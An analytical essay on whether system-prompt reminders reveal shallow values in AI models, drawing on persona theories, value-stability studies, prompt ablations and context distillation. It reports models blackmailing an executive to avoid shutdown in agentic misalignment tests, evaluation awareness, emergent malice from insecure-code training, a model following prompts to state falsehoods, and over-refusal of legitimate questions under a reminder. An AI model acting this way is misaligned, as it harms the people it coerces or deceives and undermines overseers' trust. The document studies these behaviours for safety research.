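Those who could cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books. The researchers concluded that many people cheat a little as long as they can still think of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes it harder to do both. The result was well suited to defending models that depend on reminders, because it suggested that people who sincerely value honesty act on it more reliably when reminded of it.

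The result of Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) did not replicate. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment with 5,786 students, following a preregistered plan that the original researchers had vetted. The main analysis used 4,674 participants from 19 laboratories. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments reported solving an average of 0.11 *more* grids than those who had recalled books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). Seven of the 19 laboratories found a difference in the original direction, but all seven confidence intervals included zero. The effect did not depend significantly on how religious the participants were.

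There was also little cheating to prevent. After recalling books, participants who could cheat reported solving only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original study. Verschuere and colleagues also compared the reports of participants who could cheat with the number of correct solutions that experimenters had verified for those who could not. The reports were higher by 0.56 grids after recalling books and by 0.83 after recalling the commandments. Some of this excess may come from participants who solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers. If the rest was cheating, recalling the commandments did not reduce it.

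Defenders should therefore stop citing this experiment. It tested only one indirect reminder, on students with small sums at stake, so it does not show that reminders never help people. A system prompt also differs from a list of commandments that someone tries to remember, because it contains instructions from somebody in charge. The closer human parallel may be Milgram's experimenter, whose instructions had a very large effect on people's behaviour, for the worse. A large reminder effect in a model could likewise come from obedience rather than from the model recalling its own values.

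### Filing a form and refraining from blackmail

The best objection to comparing models with people is that a decent person may need reminding to file a form, but not to refrain from blackmail. Critics of situationism came close to this objection when defending human character. Metapsychology's *Lack of Character*, a review of Doris's later book, objects that picking up papers is too minor to reveal much. Even if finding a dime determines whether someone helps with them, it may not determine whether the same person intervenes in a mugging. *Errors about errors* (2002) similarly complains that the experiments test behaviour at the margins of the trait. If these critics are right, ordinary people's small lapses do not excuse a model that needs a reminder to avoid serious harm.

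Doris quotes John McDowell's idea that a good character "silences" temptations to vice. An honest person who learns a colleague's secret does not weigh what they could gain from blackmail. If a sentence in the system prompt determines whether a model blackmails someone, then blackmail was an option the model would take.

When an act is obviously wrong, the innocent explanations for it are ruled out. A well-read model knows that blackmail is wrong, blackmail is not one of several acceptable policies an operator might choose, and its wrongness is hard to overlook while writing the threat. The remaining explanation is that the motive to avoid blackmail is missing or weak. With the form, any of the innocent explanations could easily be true. Gravity also matters, because a value that gives way when a great deal is at stake must be weak, or must have been outweighed by something very strong.

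We can put this in terms of evidence. Let V mean that the model holds the value and F that it fails without a reminder. The failure multiplies the odds against V by

P(F | not V) / P(F | V)

Suppose that agents who lack the relevant value forget the form 60% of the time and agents who hold it forget 40% of the time. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began with a 20% credence that the model lacks the value would end with about 27%. For blackmail, suppose the figures are 30% and 1%. The ratio is then 30, and the same 20% rises to about 88%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact size, and it shows that the same reminder effect can be very weak evidence in one case and very strong evidence in another.

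Milgram's results complicate this a little, because ordinary people did something that was gravely and fairly obviously wrong. But an experimenter was telling them to go on, so the results show that pressure can override a value, which is different from needing a reminder without such pressure. The same distinction applies to agentic misalignment tests, which are staged scenarios where a model working as an agent can gain by harmful acts such as blackmail. How much a failure in these tests reveals depends on how much pressure the model was under and whether it treated the scenario as real.

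Some serious mistakes are not obvious. When Fable 5.1 agreed that self-harm helps a person cope, it made a mistake that a kind friend with no clinical training might also make, since agreeing can look like taking the person seriously. A system prompt that forbids such agreement partly supplies professional knowledge. The failure matters a great deal to the person in the conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of a missing value than a blackmail threat would be.

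## The view that a model has no values apart from its current role

The argument about blackmail depends on the assumption that a model contains one agent, whose motive to refrain is either strong or weak. Some researchers reject that assumption. A language model can write as a counsellor, a con man or a seventeenth-century bishop, and these researchers regard the helpful assistant as one more character. If they are right, "the model's values" can only mean the values of the character it is playing in a given context. A reminder would then affect which character is writing, and it would make no sense to ask how deep the model's own values go.

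### One model, many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chatbot that a developer makes by giving a base model only a short description of an assistant and some sample dialogue. As the conversation grows, it adds to or overrides that description, so the character can change without anyone intending it.

Shanahan and colleagues think that at any point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new piece of text rules some of them out. They don't think the model picks one character at the start and keeps to it. They see a similar process in a guessing game. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will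 sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. (A model that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording its choice.) *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes assistants in similar terms, with a helpful assistant as the default character.

We can write this as a sum over possible characters k:

P(y | x, c; w) = Σₖ P(k | x, c; w) · P(y | k, x, c; w)

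Suppose that without a reminder the model writes as a careful character 70% of the time and as a careless one 30% of the time. The careful character replies safely in 99% of cases and the careless one in 40%, so the overall rate of safe replies is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 81%. If a reminder raises the careful character's share to 95%, the overall rate rises to about 96%. The reminder adds about 15 points without making either character more careful. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents such characters internally, so the formula describes behaviour rather than a mechanism.

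When users get a chatbot to threaten them, Shanahan and colleagues think this shows only that a model trained on every kind of human writing can produce unpleasant characters. They reject the conclusion, which some users draw, that the threats reveal what the model is really like, because with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". By the same reasoning, neither unsafe replies without a reminder nor safe replies with one reveal a model's real values. But their paper deals with base models, before any reinforcement learning, so extending the argument to today's assistants requires an account of what post-training does.

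### Training as evidence about a character

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist supplied part of that account in *the void* (2025). According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, developers first asked models to write as a helpful AI assistant when the training data contained no such assistant. Prompts and training specified little about the character, so models had to fill in the rest, and later models learned from what people had written about earlier ones. In the discussion below the essay, nostalgebraist suggests that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants are either choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or models' attempts to supply missing details. On this account, a model that needs a reminder might be playing a character that nobody fully defined.

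Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a more exact version. All three work at Anthropic. They propose that pretraining teaches a model a range of possible characters, some more probable than others, and that post-training examples then act as evidence about which of them the assistant is. A simplified formula for this is

P(k | D, c) ∝ P(k) · P(D | k) · P(c | k)

where P(k) is the probability of character k after pretraining, D is the post-training data and c is the context. Training data and prompts enter the formula in the same way, each favouring the characters that fit them.

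This explains some otherwise odd results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Somebody who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is not evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that the internal patterns behind traits such as sycophancy respond to both system prompts and training data.

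A small result in *EigenBench* also fits this view. An unmodified Llama model scored 1426 on a scale of how loving its replies were. It scored 1579 with a prompt describing a loving character and 1573 after fine-tuning on the same description. Nobody pushed either version to behave differently, so the scores don't show which change would last longer.

Marks and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than the theatre comparison suggests. They are wary of attributing values to a model but find it sensible to attribute them to the assistant character, as readers do with people in a novel. They are also unsure whether the character explains everything an assistant does. They discuss the possibility that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A model trained to keep people engaged might change character whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of its characters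 cared about engagement. Such a model would have something like a goal that belonged to no role, which the radical view rules out.

### What persists when the role changes

If values belong entirely to roles, they should change when the role does. The split in *EigenBench*, with 79% of the variance in trust scores going to the prompt and 21% to the model, looks like good evidence that they mostly do. Chang and colleagues, who designed the test, had all 25 combinations of model and prompt answer questions and also judge one another's answers against eight criteria of kindness. The judges didn't know who had written an answer, and they kept their own persona prompts while judging. A statistical model turned the verdicts into numbers Tᵢⱼ, for how much judge i trusts candidate j, and the final scores t satisfy

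tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

so the opinions of highly rated judges count for more. The scores rank the 25 combinations against each other on kindness. They don't measure safety, and a model with the corporate prompt could score badly and still refuse every dangerous request.

Chang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the five prompts. Differences between those averages made up 21% of the variation, and the researchers attributed the other 79% to the prompt. That 79% includes variation that arises because the same prompt affects models differently. If model A scores 10 with a gentle prompt and 0 with a blunt one, and model B does the reverse, both models average 5, so this method would attribute 100% of the variation to the prompt. But both prompts also average 5, so knowing the prompt alone would not help predict a score. The 79% is therefore the most that the prompts could explain by themselves.

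The 21% is also weak support for Chang and colleagues' conclusion that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, though the conclusion may well be right. If the 25 scores were shuffled at random among the combinations, differences between the models' averages would still account for (5 − 1)/(25 − 1) of the variance on average, or about 17%. Whether 21% is clearly more than chance depends on how much of the other 79% comes from the prompts alone, which can't be determined from the published split.

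Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, used lighter prompts and found more persistence. They asked eight models whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, then asked again after a one-sentence prompt that gave the model an identity. The four ratings did not change when a model was told that it was a philosopher, and they changed slightly when it was told that it was a tax accountant or an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Answers to a longer survey, with 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and society, were less stable. The tax-evasion prompt changed the most positions, notably moral and social ones. In these models, basic beliefs about the world held steady while moral positions partly followed the role, which counts against the idea that values are the stable part.

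The role-play view can explain the steady beliefs. The word "philosopher" doesn't specify whether the world is safe, so the model has to fill that in, and its usual character is the obvious source. The view has more trouble explaining why Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play an accountant who helps with tax evasion. A model that took its values only from the role in its context would have had no reason to decline one. A defender can say that the assistant character declined the role, but then that character was strong enough to resist an instruction to become someone else.

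Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that a post-trained Llama model rated the world as markedly less good, safe and alive than its base version did. They did not try the identity prompts on this pair, so the comparison with prompting is indirect, but it suggests that post-training can change beliefs that a short prompt barely changes. Training and prompts might still have the same kind of effect, with the effect of training being much larger.

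Answers can also change when the role stays the same. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each, with randomness set low. Answers to maths problems stayed stable, but more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers on a subjective task, guessing which emoji belonged to a tweet. A model could be inconsistent on that task and still give stable answers about cruelty.

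Their larger experiment is more relevant. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on a map of ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement, alongside survey answers from about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied around a stable centre, and the answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models do have values, meaning a stable structure of preferences that shows in many contexts. A defender of the role-play view could accept all the data and say that the default assistant was answering consistently. But the researchers also report that prompts can shift some of these values, while correcting others requires changing the weights. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that context determines everything.

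Perhaps the most interesting test had the model write part of a user's message instead of the assistant's reply. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks for the assistant, one among those the model most prefers and one among those it least prefers. The model had to continue the message, including the result of the toss. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the preferred task by a wide margin, while its base model was typically close to even.

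Post-training had therefore given the model a preference that affected what it wrote in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself might have acquired the preference, it might predict stories in which things go the assistant's way, or the assistant's traits might carry over to other characters. Only the first would refute the view that all values belong to characters. The effect also has limits, because outside a chat format the post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. Given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and wrote more of the file. But the models strongly resisted writing some extremely harmful material, even when there was no conversation and no assistant to play.

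### The default as a fact about the weights

When nobody assigns a role, a trained assistant answers as the assistant in one conversation after another. Because the context contains so little, this consistency must come mostly from the weights. This is the best reply to the claim that a model has no values of its own, and it works even if the assistant is a character like any other. People also speak differently to a judge and to an old friend, and *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) suggests that even people speaking as themselves are speaking as a character they have chosen. We still think it matters which character a person usually returns to.

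A model's behaviour in a role also matters for safety. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send email, the difference between playing an agent with its own goals and being one "starts to look a little moot". A blackmail threat does the victim the same harm whether or not the model was playing a role when it sent it.

The role-play view is right that a default can be more or less stable. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist wants refusals to follow so naturally from Claude's character that nobody has to wonder whether the model will interpret "Claude" as someone who would comply this time. Greater capability may not produce this stability. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), nostalgebraist finds the personas of recent assistants less coherent than those of older ones. These are one person's impressions,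 however, and a more varied personality need not mean less reliable values.

The formula from the persona selection model gives a fairly clear meaning to how deep a model's values are. Suppose training leaves one model with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a careful character over a careless one, and a second model with odds of 9,999 to 1. With an empty context they behave almost the same, acting carefully 99% and 99.99% of the time. If both then receive a long conversation that fits the careless character a thousand times better than the careful one, the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1 in the first model and 10 to 1 in the second, so the first is careful about 9% of the time and the second about 91%.

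## What a reminder adds: experiments that remove or change the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest part of a model's context to change, because a tester with API access can delete or rewrite it and keep everything else the same. Experiments that do this are called system-prompt ablations. They measure the reminder effect, which is the difference in how often the model behaves safely with and without the reminder.

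In an invented example, model A behaves safely on 95% of tasks with a reminder and 60% without it, while model B behaves safely on 95% and 94%. The reminder effect is 35 points for model A and 1 point for model B. A tester who always included the reminder would see no difference between them. The difference would appear when a company built a product on model A and left the reminder out.

Small effects are hard to measure. If p₁ and p₀ are the two rates and each comes from n independent runs, the standard error of the gap is

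√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way for model A and 6 for model B. Model A clearly depends on its reminder, but model B's true effect could be zero or 5 points. Measuring that effect to within one point would take about 4,000 runs per condition.

### Four texts to compare

Suppose a model answers a pharmacy's customers, and a reminder raises its rate of safe answers from 60% to 95%. The reminder might mention a drug recall from last week, which the model could not have known about. It might repeat the rule that the model should ask what else a customer is taking. Or it might state that inspectors read the transcripts. Any of these could produce the 35-point increase, but only the last would suggest that the model cares more about inspectors than about customers.

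A better experiment would keep the requests fixed and add one of four texts of equal length: a new fact, a restatement of a rule the model already knows, a bare instruction to act on its values, or something neutral, such as the pharmacy's opening hours. The neutral text matters because any added paragraph can change a model's behaviour, whatever it contains. If n is the neutral text, the effect of a reminder's content is

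P(safe | x, c + r; w) − P(safe | x, c + n; w)

The table gives invented results for three models that all start at 60% and reach about 95% with the right text.

| Added text | Model lacks a fact | Model overlooks a known rule | Model acts only on explicit orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral text | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| New fact | 95% | 62% | 61% |
| Known rule, restated | 62% | 95% | 95% |
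| "Act on your values" | 61% | 91% | 62% |

The bare instruction is the most informative of the four because it doesn't name a rule. If it works almost as well as stating the rule, the model must be getting the rule from its weights. If only the explicit rule works, the model may not have learned the rule, or may have learned it but follow it only when told to. Asking the model about the rule in a separate conversation would help distinguish these two cases.

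Even then, an instruction to act on one's values might work because it suggests that somebody is judging. Researchers could test for this with a text that says only that someone will review the work. They could also add a text that *permits* the harmful act. A model that follows the prohibition and the permission equally readily is probably obeying whoever wrote the prompt. Such obedience can work against a trained value. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, another of its 2026 models, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows system prompts that call for false statements.

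### Prohibiting blackmail

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers then added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt, including one against using people's personal affairs as leverage. These made blackmail less frequent but did not stop it.

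A well-read model already knows that blackmail is wrong, so the prohibition's effect did not come from telling it something new. If a model still resorted to blackmail after being given the rule, that reflects worse on its values than blackmail in the runs without the prohibition.

Later tests covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. In these tests, the reminder was a line instructing the model not to jeopardize human safety.

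| Model | Blackmail without the line | Blackmail with the line | Reminder effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | +85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% | +82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | +35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% | +21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | +14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The reminder effect was close to zero for both DeepSeek Chat, which usually resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4.7, which never did. A small effect is therefore reassuring only if the model already behaves well without the reminder. In DeepSeek Chat, it means the reminder failed. Ranking these models by reminder effect alone would put GPT-4.1 near the bottom, although with one extra line it was far safer than DeepSeek Chat.

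The size of the effect also depends on the task. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the line made a difference of 35 points on blackmail, 42 on leaking confidential documents, and about 80 in a scenario where the model could cancel the rescue of a trapped man. One explanation is that the model applied the line literally, since cancelling a rescue endangers someone's safety more clearly than blackmail does. The large effect on leaks fits this explanation less well.

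In other runs, GPT-4.1's prompt said that a compliance team would review its actions. Blackmail fell only to 71%, compared with 9% under the safety line. The prospect of being caught therefore probably explains little of the safety line's effect on GPT-4.1. The comparison is imperfect because mentioning a compliance team also hints that there are rules to follow.

Permission had a large effect on some models too. When the prompt permitted any strategy, Ministral 8B's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stayed at zero under every version of the prompt. Anthropic credits changes in its safety training for the improvement in its own models. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, may partly explain its results.

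### Pointing back to rules already in the prompt

In the blackmail tests, the reminder added a rule to the context. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested reminders that only pointed back to rules already there. They gave models narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers, with system prompts listing what to answer and what to refuse. They then asked the models legitimate questions, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of the job.

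The researchers combined the results into one score,

S = 2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of legitimate questions the model accepted and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that accepts everything.

The reminder came after the user's message. It told the model to disregard the text above, return to the system prompt and then respond appropriately.

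| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 53.9 → 95.0 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 65.1 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 89.0 → 91.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | 63.9 → 51.2 |

Llama's score rose by 41 points, and its refusals of disguised questions rose by 81 points. The reminder contained no new facts or rules about which topics to refuse, so the model had apparently been failing to apply a rule it already had. But the reminder also gave the model a new instruction, to disregard what the user had written. That instruction had a drawback for Gemma, which refused many more disguised questions but also almost two-thirds of the legitimate ones, so its score fell.

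Lei and colleagues also tried an instruction that didn't mention the rules and only told the model to rewrite the user's question in its simplest form and then respond. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, this raised refusals of disguised questions from 27.8% to 75.1%, close to the 80.0% it reached with the pointer to the system prompt. Phi-4 apparently followed its rules fairly well once the question was stated plainly. Llama reached only 37.1% with the rewriting instruction, so the disguise accounted for less of its failure. The two models failed the same test for partly different reasons, and testing only one reminder would have hidden this.

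These results concern obedience to an operator more than moral values, because an assistant that answers a bank customer's physics question breaks the operator's rule but doesn't hurt anyone. They do show that a model can have a rule in its context and be able to follow it, but still usually fail to do so.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six older models conflicting formatting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Adding a sentence that told the model to always follow the system prompt's constraint raised GPT-4o's obedience to the system prompt from 47.0% to 63.8%, and that of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 14.2% to 31.7%. Without a conflict, both models followed such instructions about 90% of the time.

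In another version, the system prompt also repeated the user's task, such as writing a blog post about Japan. This added no rule or emphasis, so it is fairly close to the neutral text in the four-way comparison. GPT-4o's obedience fell from 47.0% to 31.3%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. Adding text with no guidance on how to behave can evidently change the result by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Without a neutral text for comparison, researchers running an ablation can mistake a change like this for the effect of a reminder.

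### General sentences, principles and rules

Reminders also differ in how detailed they are. A small experiment compared two models with about 8 billion weights each, a DeepSeek model with little safety training and a related model with much more. It used three system prompts, which were a few general sentences about being helpful and harmless, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of rules. The experimenter tested each model with no system prompt, with each prompt alone, and with every combination of the three. The test included 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake, and 100 knowledge questions, and the experimenter ran it three times on fresh samples.

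Every prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmful requests. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on these requests came within five points of the safety-trained model's, and it refused about half as many of the difficult harmless requests. The safety-trained model refused at least 98% of those harmless requests, so the prompted model could do better without being very discerning. The two models also had different base models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

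Neither principles nor rules worked clearly better. The short general prompt made the DeepSeek model refuse more harmless requests than the longer prompts did, perhaps because it left unclear what counted as unsafe. That prompt also told the model to refuse unsafe requests, so it differs from the bare "act on your values" instruction in the four-way comparison. The experiment shows that this model already knew enough about harm to act on a brief instruction, but did not usually refuse unsafe requests without one.

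### Facts from earlier conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about risks that came up in a person's earlier conversations. A request that looks ordinary by itself can be worrying given something the person wrote last week. Another model writes the notes, and ChatGPT receives them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. With the notes, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe responses 39% more often for suicide and self-harm and 52% more often for harm to others, on difficult test cases spread over several conversations.

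The notes state facts, not rules, so they are reminders only in a loose sense. Like the line about the closed helpline in Claude's prompt, they give the model information it would otherwise lack. If the model replies unsafely without them, that is almost no evidence about its values.

But we can't credit the notes with the whole improvement, because OpenAI also trained the model to use this kind of context more carefully. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points. If a model started at 60% safe responses, a relative increase of 39% would take it to about 83%, while an increase of 39 points would take it to 99%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they presumably contain some errors.

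OpenAI could isolate the effect of the notes by testing the newly trained model with the correct note, with no note, and with an equally long note about something harmless. Testing the older model the same way would show how much the training contributed.

### Permission to answer

A system prompt can also affect whether a model reveals a value. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of moral, religious and political attitudes. He asked each question five times with a system prompt and five times without one. The prompt told the model that it was completing a survey and should select the option that best represented its view, without explaining its reasoning.

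Removing the system prompt raised the refusal rate from 14.9% to 44.4%. Many of the extra refusals came on questions about religion or about which groups the model would accept as neighbours, where it often replied that it had no personal beliefs. But its answers hardly changed on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the prompt. Twenty-five were identical, and the average shift over the 33 was 0.21 scale points. The largest shift was on the acceptability of prostitution, which it rated 5 out of 10 with the prompt and 7 without.

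Pourdavood concludes that the prompt allowed the model to state values it already had. That seems right for the questions the model answered both times. A separate test also supports this conclusion. When people asking for advice said which of 12 countries they were writing from, the positions implied by the model's advice did not shift significantly for any country.

This evidence doesn't cover the 22 questions that the model always refused without the prompt, since there are no answers to compare. The rise in refusals may also be partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted any survey answer longer than 150 characters as a refusal. The prompt that Pourdavood removed had told the model to keep its answers short, so some of the "refusals" could have been answers with an explanation attached.

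This prompt never told the model what to value, so removing it does not test whether Claude needs moral reminders. Removing it had a large effect on how often the model refused but almost none on the answers it gave, so the size of the effect depends on which of these is measured. Stated attitudes are also easier to keep constant than conduct, because a survey gives the model no reason to act against them.

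### Lines that leave the prompt and return

Anthropic's published system prompts offer rougher evidence. If a model needed a line in its prompt and its successor behaves well without it, training may now produce the behaviour that the line used to produce. But the model and the prompt usually change together, so the text of the prompts alone cannot establish this.

The clearest cases are those where either the system prompt or the model's training changed, but not both. In November 2025, Anthropic added a line to the system prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, saying that Claude can insist on respectful treatment when a person is rude. Willison (2025) recorded the same line in the prompt for the new Opus 4.5. Sonnet and Haiku had already been released, so if the line changed how they responded to insults, the change came from the prompt, not from new training.

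A prompt can also supply facts that are missing from a model's training data, and developers can remove them once training covers them. Claude Opus 5's prompt, quoted by Willison (2026), says that US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models in June, because this happened after the model's training data ended. The prompt for Opus 4.6 included a sentence about who the American president was. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that the sentence was dropped once the newer model's training data covered the fact.

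Habits are less predictable. The prompt for Opus 4.6 had a rule against the words "genuinely" and "honestly". The prompt for Opus 4.7 didn't, and Willison supposes this was because the new model no longer had the habit. By September the rule was back, in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that somebody reported it too late. Opus and Fable are different models, so a habit that training removed from one could easily appear in the other. It seems that even a preference for certain words may have to be trained again in each new model.

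Anthropic has added safety rules to its system prompts as well as removing them. Opus 4.7's prompt gained a much longer section on child safety and a new rule against giving precise diet or exercise figures to people who show signs of disordered eating. In June, Anthropic wrote that prompt updates had largely dealt with Fable 5's weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and child safety. But the company cut 80% of the system prompt for its programming tool, Claude Code. An Anthropic employee told The Decoder that the newest models work better with fewer instructions and examples. That could mean they need fewer reminders, but the employee was talking about performance in general, and a shorter prompt can still contain as many safety rules.

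Willison's comparison of the two prompts shows that Fable 5.1's no longer has Fable 5's rules against fostering reliance on the model, thanking people merely for reaching out, or asking them to keep talking. This deletion is harder to interpret. Breunig suggests that the rules may have made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably, that they reduced use of the product. A third possibility is that training had made them unnecessary. Running Fable 5.1 with and without the old rules, on conversations with lonely or distressed people, would help settle which explanation is right. If the model still avoids encouraging dependence without the rules, training has probably made them unnecessary. If it doesn't, Anthropic has removed a reminder that the model needed.

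## Whether a trained trait holds better than a prompted one

If a developer trains a model to do what a line in its system prompt tells it to do, the model may behave the same after the line is deleted. The behaviour now comes from the weights, but it isn't necessarily harder to disrupt. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same trait through prompting or through training and putting both versions under the same pressure.

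### Moving a prompt into the weights

The most direct way to turn a prompted behaviour into a trained one is context distillation. In its simplest form, the developer adds a prompt, has the model answer many requests, deletes the prompt, and trains the model on the requests and replies that remain. Training minimises

L(w′) = Σ_y P(y | x, r; w) · log [ P(y | x, r; w) / P(y | x; w′) ], averaged over the requests x

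where r is the prompt, w the original weights, which stay fixed, and w′ the weights that training adjusts. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between the old model with the prompt and the new model without it. Suppose the prompted model adds a safety warning 90% of the time and the unprompted one 50%. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training raises the unprompted rate to 85%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

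Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They put it in front of existing text, rather than sampling replies, and recorded their largest model's 50 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models without the prompt to match those probabilities. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have trained the models to predict more text like the prompt. For example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list predicts more lists starting at 1.

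Prompting and distillation reduced toxic text by similar amounts, but people who compared the two versions in conversation preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

If distillation succeeds, the new model does without the prompt what the old one did with it. The measured need for a reminder can disappear even though nobody has given the model a better reason for acting well, so someone who thought the old model's values were shallow would have little cause to change their mind. This is a problem for the argument that a model which needs reminding doesn't hold the value. The distillation objective also averages only over the training requests, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model behaves in long conversations or with hostile users.

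*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which the model practises on its own writing. The model answers without the prompt, while a frozen teacher that has the prompt rates each token. This gives the model feedback on its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying the teacher's text. After a safety prompt was distilled this way, three small models were better at labelling hateful or offensive statements than their prompted versions. Llama 3.1 scored 79.6%, compared with 75.3% when prompted. But the distilled models had also practised on similar statements, and a model that labels abuse correctly can still write it.

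Deleting the prompt before training matters. In *P^2O* (2026), a maths model reached 65.2% accuracy when the researchers deleted the helpful prompts before training on the solutions. When they left the prompts in, the model reached only 55.6% when tested without them, below the 60.5% from an ordinary reinforcement learning method, because it had learned to solve problems with the prompts' help.

### Telling a trained persona to drop the act

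*EigenBench* found that prompting and fine-tuning made a Llama model about equally loving, but it didn't test either version under pressure to behave differently. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) did test models under such pressure. It gave 11 personas to three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with between 4 and 8 billion weights. Most were styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or over-apologetic. Three had more to do with values: a loving assistant, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a malicious one that hid harm in helpful-sounding advice.

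Each persona started as about ten first-person statements. In the first stage of training, called distillation, a larger model read the statements and answered requests in character, while the small model answered the same requests without the statements. Training then taught the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. In the second stage, called introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It then trained on all 12,000 texts.

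The researchers compared four ways of producing a persona:

- putting the statements in the system prompt
- activation steering, which adds a pattern associated with the trait to the model's internal state as it writes
- distillation alone
- distillation followed by introspection

Every version answered 500 ordinary requests, then answered them again with each of eight added instructions to stop role-playing and reply as itself. To check whether the persona remained, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which of the 11 personas had produced a reply. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each persona's replies that it found, and has a maximum of 1. If a version went back to replying as the usual helpful assistant, the classifier would tend to guess wrong.

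Prompted personas broke most easily. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The two types of trained persona had the highest average scores across the models, and those trained with both distillation and introspection did better than those trained with distillation alone.

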